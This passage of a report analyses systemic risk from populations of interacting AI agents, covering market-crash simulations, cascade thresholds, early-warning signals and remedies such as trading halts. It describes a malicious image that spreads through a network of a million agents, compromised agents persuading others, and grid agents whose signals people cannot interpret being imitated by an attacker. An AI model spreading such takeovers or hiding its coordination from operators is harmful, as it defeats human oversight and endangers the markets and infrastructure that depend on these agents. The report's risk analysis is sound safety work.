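Kohli's main simulations instead use a square-root rule, under which selling four times as much moves the price only twice as far. Researchers have observed this pattern for large orders. Each further round of selling then has less effect in proportion to its size, and no critical share appears. The measure of severe loss is the five-day fall caused by agents that is exceeded only 1% of the time. It rises smoothly from 0.62% of the market's value when agents manage 1% of the market to 1.41% at 5% and 2.16% at 15%.

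Even with proportional impact and selling rules for everyone, the estimated κ reached only 0.06 as α rose to 20%. By the formula, κ would reach 1 only if α exceeded 300%, which is impossible. This estimate is an average, though, and feedback is stronger when markets are volatile. The square-root rule might also fail when buyers disappear, as many did in the 2010 crash.

Kohli compared several remedies with agents managing 5% of the market.

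| Remedy | Change in severe loss |
|---|---|
| Ten equal AI providers | 0% |
| Twice as large a client-specific share of opinion | +6% |
| Random noise in opinions | up to +12% |
| Spreading trades over five days | −24% |
| A cap on agents' trading when it becomes very heavy | −35% |
| Different settings for different clients' selling rules | −52% |
| The last three together | −63% |

The combination had no measurable cost for clients. The most effective part depends on the selling rule. When all agents sold in response to volatility, varying the settings reduced severe losses by 65%, and slower trading reduced them by 19%. When all agents sold after losses, slower trading reduced severe losses by 34%, while varying the settings had no clear effect.

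An error by one provider still does less damage in a market with more providers. Kohli made one provider's agents too pessimistic about returns for five days. The market fell by up to 1.05% when that provider served 80% of clients and by 0.19% when it was one of ten equal providers. When the same error affected every provider, the market fell by about 1.2%, however many providers there were.

This test also shows that the main result depends heavily on the kind of opinion agents share. Concentration hardly affects market-wide selling when agents prefer some stocks to others, but affects it a lot when they turn against all stocks together. Meng and Chen's market has only one risky asset, so every shared opinion is about the whole market. That partly explains why they recommend more varied models while Kohli recommends more varied selling rules. A regulator would need to know which kind of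 opinion real AI advisers share, and that can't be determined from either model.

The 2020 crash was the worst case among the historical episodes Kohli replayed. Agents managing 10% of the market would have deepened the 39.7% fall by 8.6 percentage points, or by 2.5 with the combined remedies. In 2008, they would have sold early and bought back before the low point, making the fall 1.5 points shallower. These figures assume that other investors would not have learned to anticipate the agents' sales. Such anticipation could have softened the falls or made them worse.

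### Reported crashes

Some vendors' blogs attribute market crashes in February and March 2026 to AI traders. No regulator, exchange or major news organisation appears to have confirmed these accounts, so we shouldn't count them as evidence. Investors can also sell because they are worried about AI itself. InvestmentNews' *Why are investors (and many others) so scared of AI right now?* describes uncertainty about who will benefit first from the technology, which could cause prices to fall even in a market with no AI traders.

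It would currently be difficult to confirm that AI agents had caused a crash. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey from November, found no study that had measured herding among agents trading in live markets or recorded coordination between agents at different firms. Standard measures could show whether agents' trades cluster on one side of the market, but not why. Investigators would need to know which account made each trade, as they did for the 2010 crash, and also which model and rules controlled the account and what information the agent had when it decided to trade.

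## Could AI populations cross a catastrophic threshold? The argument premise by premise

Nobody has shown that interacting AI agents have caused a market crash or any other disaster on that scale. The argument that they could do so rests on five premises:

1. Many AI agents will act on one another's outputs, or on something those outputs change, such as a price.
2. The agents' influence on one another will be strong compared with the noise and diversity in their behaviour.
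3. Their networks will let this influence reach most of the population.
4. The resulting cascade or collective state will do serious harm.
5. Nothing will stop it in time.

All five premises have to hold. If each had an 80% chance of being true and they were independent, the chance of all five would be 33%. They probably aren't independent, because agents communicating quickly and with few resources would make several of them true together. The chance of all five in this example would therefore be between 33% and 80%.

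### Scenarios and evidence

Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, come closest to making the whole argument. They expect networks of AI agents to be faster and more densely linked than human ones, and larger because software is easy to copy. They think many of the agents will probably run on a few similar models. They warn that a gradual change in the links of such a network could suddenly change how the whole network behaves. They support parts of this with experiments, but acknowledge that researchers have mostly studied such instabilities in small, abstract games with simple AI systems.

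*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025), a study from the Fraunhofer FOKUS institute in Berlin, develops two scenarios. In the first, AI agents trade electricity and help run the grid. An optimistic forecast for renewable power leads some trading agents to buy. Others buy because the price is rising, and news reports about the rise attract more buyers. The bubble bursts when, for example, a large power plant fails. In a more severe version, the agents that coordinate the grid develop their own signals, which people can't interpret. An attacker learns to imitate these signals, coordination breaks down and blackouts spread.

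In the second scenario, agents working for welfare offices share their assessments of citizens. An early mistake about one person spreads from agent to agent and becomes an unofficial social score. Darius and colleagues knew of no welfare office that used such systems, and they say the outcome isn't inevitable. Their evidence comes from related cases, such as herding in energy markets, cyberattacks on power grids, and discrimination by single algorithms like the Dutch system SyRI.

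In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) give a mathematical version of the argument that combines shared models, contagion and attackers. They describe their numbers as illustrative and say that calibrating them to real data is the central open problem.

### How often agents consult one another

AI agents already post on the same forums and trade in the same markets, so many will probably act on one another's outputs. Whether they cross the threshold depends on how many of their decisions this affects. Suppose the agents in a well-mixed group consult the others in only one update out of five, and otherwise answer at random. The average opinion m then satisfies m = 0.2 × tanh(bm), where b is the strength of influence, and the group stays near an even split unless b exceeds 5. An agent that mostly reads its user's files and test results might also be influenced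 by other agents in only a small share of its decisions.

That could change quickly. Hammond and colleagues suggest that AI agents may come to prefer dealing with other AI agents, which are faster, cheaper and always available. They also point out that a developer's update could accidentally connect a vast number of agents and applications at once.

### Would better models follow the crowd?

The measured couplings of language models lie on both sides of the critical value, so it matters how coupling will change as models improve. In the experiments by De Marzo and colleagues, stronger models could generally keep larger groups in agreement. But those agents chose between meaningless opinions, so they had little basis for choosing except the majority's opinion. An agent with good evidence of its own has less reason to follow others, and a better model should weigh that evidence better.

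Agents that weigh evidence well can also follow the crowd, as the Federal Reserve's AI traders did once their prompts explained when this would be profitable. But as with informational cascades, a harmful consensus among such agents would be easier to break than one based on conformity.

Models may also become more alike as they improve. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, seven models responded to 64 market scenarios. The part of their trading that wasn't explained by the gap between price and true value was more strongly correlated between more capable models, whether or not they came from the same company. Averaging over even a thousand of these models would only about halve the variance of that unexplained part, which is what averaging over two independent models would do.

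The evidence for this trend is weaker than the reported statistics suggest, because the 21 pairs are drawn from only seven models and so aren't independent. The models also answered separately, so their similarity reflects a common cause rather than coupling. That similarity could still bring a population closer to tipping by making all its agents lean the same way.

Varied dispositions have the opposite effect, because they make a population respond more gradually to a common push. We don't know how much dispositions vary among deployed agents.

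### Separate systems and spreading messages

Companies usually run their agents in separate systems with limited access to one another, and they often replace the models and prompts. Both practices make influence less likely to reach most of the population.

In the long run, however, groups stay independent only if they are almost completely separated. In two well-mixed groups of 50 agents, each with b = 1.5 internally, a total pull of only 0.02 from the other group would raise an undecided agent's chance of a yes from 50% to at most 51%. Because each group acts as a bloc, these small pulls add up, and the two groups are on the same side about 80% of the time. But a group of this size takes thousands of sweeps, on average, to change sides. If its operators replace the agents or their tasks more often than that, the two groups may never come to agree.

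How far influence travels also depends on what the agents pass on. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite 100 news articles repeatedly in different styles, then tested whether it could still answer factual questions about the originals. Accuracy fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite, dropping by roughly 6% of its remaining value each time. They present this as an example of errors building up in AI networks. It also illustrates influence fading along a line, because the original article matters less at each step.

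A message doesn't fade if it makes every agent forward an exact copy. Hammond and colleagues describe work by Gu and colleagues in which a single malicious image could take over a network of up to a million agents, and the number of steps grew only with the logarithm of the population. If the number of affected agents doubles at each step, 20 steps are enough to reach a million. This is good evidence that influence can reach an entire population of AI agents. But Gu and colleagues designed the image to spread, so we can't infer that ordinary mistakes would spread this way.

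Restricting technical access might not stop such an attack, because in Nagaraj and Lee's model a compromised agent can also persuade others through ordinary messages. If persuasion alone can sustain an outbreak, dividing up the technical network does not contain it.

### When agreement does harm

Agreement between agents is often useful. In experiments by El and colleagues, discussion improved the answers to mathematics problems. In the simulated market of *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, prices tracked the asset's true value more closely as language models replaced traders who bought and sold at random.

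The benefit disappeared when every agent received eight comments claiming that the displayed value was 25–30% too high. With only language models trading, pricing errors rose to between five and seven times the baseline. The share of orders that pushed the price towards the true value fell from 100% with neutral comments to between 42% and 68%, depending on the model. But the comments also told the agents to trade on the lower estimate, so part of the effect may be due to agents obeying a bad instruction that they all received at the same time.

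To be catastrophic, a cascade would have to prevent the population from recovering, or do permanent damage before it recovered. Flash crashes are large pricing errors, but they mostly reverse within minutes, and the one in 2010 did so while the original seller was still selling.

### What would make a cascade irreversible

Hysteresis could prevent recovery. If a temporary push moves a well-mixed group with b = 1.5 to 93% yes, the group stays there after the push ends.

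One objection is that operators can restart AI agents but not people. Restarting works if it includes every agent, but a partial restart can fail. Suppose 90% of a large group say yes, operators restart 90% of the agents, and the restarted agents begin evenly split. The agents left running still mostly say yes, so the overall share is 54%, and it returns to 90% after about eight sweeps. Saved messages and web pages could have the same effect as the agents left running. Operators would do better to cut the links between agents until all of them have restarted, or to start the new agents with the opposite opinion.

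Physical damage can outlast even a short cascade. Darius and colleagues cite the 2003 blackout in Italy, in which the power failure disrupted the communication system and that disruption made the power failure worse. Power returned within about a day, but people can die or lose essential supplies in that time. The blackout is evidence that connected infrastructure can fail in a cascade, but AI agents didn't cause it, so we would need separate evidence that they make such failures more likely.

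Links between sectors could also turn contained problems into a larger one. *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom*, an article on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, describes a fictional disaster in July 2028. A minor bug at an internet company leads AI agents to move their work to other cloud providers, whose agents mistake the requests for an attack and lock out new customers. Companies switch on their own servers, electricity demand jumps, and agents at power utilities impose rolling blackouts. Self-driving cars pull over and block ambulances, while AI traders trade on the resulting price swings.

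Each agent in the story protects its own system by passing the problem to someone else. We can express the danger with branching ratios. Suppose a failure in either the cloud or the power sector triggers, on average, 0.7 further failures in its own sector and 0.4 in the other. A regulator who looked at either sector alone would find a ratio of 0.7 and conclude that cascades die out. Across both sectors the ratio is 1.1, so cascades can grow. These numbers are invented, and the story provides no evidence about the real ones.

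Nagaraj and Lee go further and prove that, for irreversible events, no amount of monitoring changes the probability of an eventual catastrophe. They assume that nobody can intercept the irreversible action. That assumption may hold for an attack that finishes in milliseconds, but not for an action that requires a person's approval. The theorem is therefore more useful for identifying which actions need prevention than for judging how useful monitoring is in general.

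### Signs of an approaching threshold

If a population gave some warning before it tipped, people could intervene. Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues (2009), in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*, explain why this might happen. Suppose a fraction *a* of any disturbance remains at the next observation, and random shocks with variance s² arrive in between. The variance of the system's state is then

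s² / (1 − a²)

Near a threshold, the system recovers more slowly and *a* approaches 1. Successive observations become more alike, and the variance grows, roughly quadrupling as *a* rises from 0.5 to 0.9.

These signs can also precede abrupt transitions, which are the main focus of Scheffer and colleagues. The table uses the earlier example of a large well-mixed group with b = 1.5. Most of the group starts at no, and the group jumps to yes when a slowly growing common lean passes 0.2075.

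| Common lean h | Share saying yes | Sweeps for a disturbance to shrink by a factor of e |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7% | 1.7 |
| 0.15 | 12% | 2.9 |
| 0.20 | 18% | 7.6 |
| 0.207 | 20% | 28 |

The warning comes late, since most of the slowdown happens in the last few per cent of the approach. A smaller group might tip by chance before the clearest signs appear. This would probably happen in a group of 1,000 with a lean of 0.20, because a typical random swing is nearly half the distance to the point of no return.

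There is no warning if conditions change quickly. If an update to a shared model raises every agent's lean from 0 to 0.3 overnight, the last measurement before the update will show a normal recovery time. AI populations are unusually exposed to this problem because one developer can change many agents at once.

Transitions that happen purely by chance don't give useful warning either. Boettiger and Hastings (2013), in *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions*, explain that the wait for a large chance excursion grows exponentially with the square of its size, but the excursion is very quick. Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos (2013), in *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning*, show that in some ecological models even a gradual approach to collapse can give no warning, depending on the direction in which the system becomes unstable. Similarly, someone who tracked only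 the average opinion of an AI population could miss an instability that pushed two halves of the population in opposite directions.

### False alarms

Researchers have often tested warning signs on famous past collapses. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, show why this can mislead. They simulated 1,000 animal populations under constant conditions, each of which would die out if it fell below a certain size. By chance, 266 collapsed. Variance and the correlation between successive values tended to rise before these collapses, although no change in conditions was pushing the populations towards a threshold.

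A population that collapses by chance must first move in the same direction unusually many times in a row, and this streak produces the apparent warning. In their 2013 paper, Boettiger and Hastings found the same pattern before large swings in a system with only one stable state, and so no other state to tip into. A more specific test, which fits a model of an approaching threshold to the data, gave no false alarms for the 266 collapses.

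Financial data illustrate the problem of false alarms. In 115 years of the Dow Jones index, Guttal and colleagues found 16 periods in which variance rose strongly. Nine came before or around a crash or smaller crisis, and seven were false alarms. The useful signals began anywhere from three months to five years before the crisis, so they were little help in deciding when to act.

Ecologists have had mixed results with early warning signs too. Jäger and Füllsack's *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis* (2019) identifies classes of systems that always show warning signs but have no critical transitions. The review *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* recommends treating the signs as a reason to investigate further, not as definitive predictions.

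Researchers have begun to use these methods on AI agents. *Human Values Matter* (2026) compares simulated communities of language-model agents with different values. The correlation between successive states was 0.985 in one condition and 0.958 in another, and the paper interprets the higher figure as a sign of being closer to a tipping point. If disturbances fade exponentially, these figures correspond to recovery times of about 66 and 23 rounds. But slow recovery alone doesn't show that a tipping point is nearby, or that one exists.

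### Testing agents before release

We can measure AI agents' responses directly instead of waiting for warning signs. Baumann and Starnini point out that a language model given the same prompt behaves the same way in a test as in a population, whereas people may act differently in a laboratory.

Such tests can reveal dangers that passive monitoring would miss, such as a second stable state in a well-mixed group that recovers quickly from small disturbances. If we measure b as 1.5 using false reports about the majority, we can calculate how large a common lean would tip the group. Operators could also disturb a copy of the group and measure how quickly it recovers. Scheffer and colleagues suggest similar small disturbances for natural systems.

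The test is hard to make realistic. Baumann and Starnini could predict cascades because their agents saw only a post and two numbers. Real agents may have long memories and many tools, and their actions can change what they see next. *WolfSociety* (2026) simulates this kind of loop in a financial market, where messages affect trades, trades change the market, and the agents see the changed market in later rounds. To predict the result of such a loop, researchers would need to know how agents respond in states the population hasn't reached yet.

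Hammond and colleagues suggest that smaller models, trained to imitate advanced agents, could make large simulations affordable. This would work only if the imitations closely reproduced the agents' couplings, since a small error could put the simulated population on the opposite side of a threshold from the real one. Developers would also have to repeat the tests after each update. Even a developer that knows its own model well may not know which other companies' agents will interact with it.

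### Fewer links, delays and variety

Hammond and colleagues propose several ways to make populations more stable, though each has a drawback. These include limiting how many agents interact, using more diverse models and controlling when updates happen.

Limiting the number of links can reduce the total coupling. If every agent in a well-mixed group with b = 1.5 reads half as many others and each of those has the same pull as before, b falls to 0.75 and the consensus disappears. But most of the models that De Marzo and colleagues tested followed short lists of opinions more strongly than long ones, so shorter lists might not reduce b by much. Agents with fewer links also get less useful information. In threshold cascades, as in Watts's model, removing links can make a dense network easier to tip.

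Delays give people time to act, though they don't change b or the states in which a group can settle. A message that doubles its reach at every step needs 20 steps to reach a million agents. That takes 20 seconds if each step takes one second, and more than three hours if each takes ten minutes. Corrections would be just as slow, and many users pay for AI agents because they are fast. In markets, delays may also drive away the traders who would have bought during a fall.

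Models from different companies share many errors, so varying what the agents do may reduce the risks of monoculture more than using different models. In Kohli's simulations, varying the settings of clients' selling rules reduced severe losses by about half, while adding more AI providers had no effect. A company that runs several models also has to test and secure all of them, and some will be worse than the best one available. Nagaraj and Lee argue that companies will spend too little on prevention because much of the benefit goes to others.

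Staggering updates gives operators time to stop a faulty one. Suppose a group with b = 1.5 has settled mostly on no, and a faulty update gives each agent a lean of 0.3 towards yes. If all the agents receive it at once, the group switches to mostly yes. If they receive it gradually, the group switches only when about 65% of them have it.

Operators should compare updated agents with the rest instead of watching the total. When 10% of agents have the update, the share of the whole group saying yes has risen only from 7% to 8%, but it is 13% among updated agents and 7% among the others. The main drawback of updating in stages is that some agents keep the old version for longer, along with any security flaws the update was meant to fix.

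Random timing can also keep agents from selling or sending requests at the same moment. It spreads the sales or requests out without reducing their total, so it helps only if other traders or spare capacity can absorb them as they arrive.

### Do trading halts work?

Stock exchanges have more experience than anyone else with stopping cascades. The five-second pause in the 2010 flash crash came just before prices began to recover. Longer, market-wide halts have had mixed results.

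China introduced a stock market circuit breaker in January 2016. A 5% fall in the CSI 300 share index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall ended it for the day. On 4 January, the first day of trading under the rule, the index hit the 5% limit in the early afternoon and the 7% limit within minutes of reopening. On 7 January it hit both limits within half an hour of the morning opening, which included the 15-minute halt. The authorities suspended the rule that evening.

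One explanation is the magnet effect, in which traders hurry to sell because they fear that a halt will stop them from selling later. After the first Chinese halt, a further fall of only two percentage points would close the market for the day, so anyone who wanted to sell had good reason to do so immediately. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) presents a model in which the prospect of a halt increases volatility and makes prices more likely to reach the limit.

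The evidence from real markets is less clear. Cho, Russell and colleagues (2003), in *The magnet effect of price limits*, studied the Taiwan Stock Exchange, which limited how far a share's price could move in a day. They found that prices accelerated towards the upper limit, but found only weak evidence that they did so towards the lower limit. In China, investors were also worried about the currency and about large shareholders soon being free to sell, so we can't tell how much of the selling the rule caused.

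US markets halted trading for 15 minutes on four days in March 2020, each time after the S&P 500 fell 7%. The index finished those days down 7.6%, 9.5%, 12.0% and 5.2%, so the halts did not generally reverse the falls, but it never reached the next limit, at 13%. A working group of exchanges and other market participants concluded that the halts had calmed the market without doing harm, although the exchanges were partly judging their own rules. The wider gap between the US limits may have given traders less reason to rush, but four halts in one unusual month are too few to establish this.

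AI traders could strengthen the magnet effect if they learned to anticipate halts, especially if many of them used the same model and made the same prediction. An exchange could make the trigger harder to predict, but that would make it harder for investors to plan. Any halt also hurts people who need cash, because they can't sell the halted asset, and some may sell other assets instead.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) argues that financial regulators designed their tools for human failures rather than for interactions between agents. That flaw matters less for trading halts, which respond to prices no matter who is trading. The bigger problem is that most AI agents don't interact through an exchange, and nobody has the authority or the technical means to pause all the agents that exchange messages across companies. Some agents are also too important to pause, because stopping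 a power grid or a hospital for 15 minutes may cause the damage that the halt was supposed to prevent.
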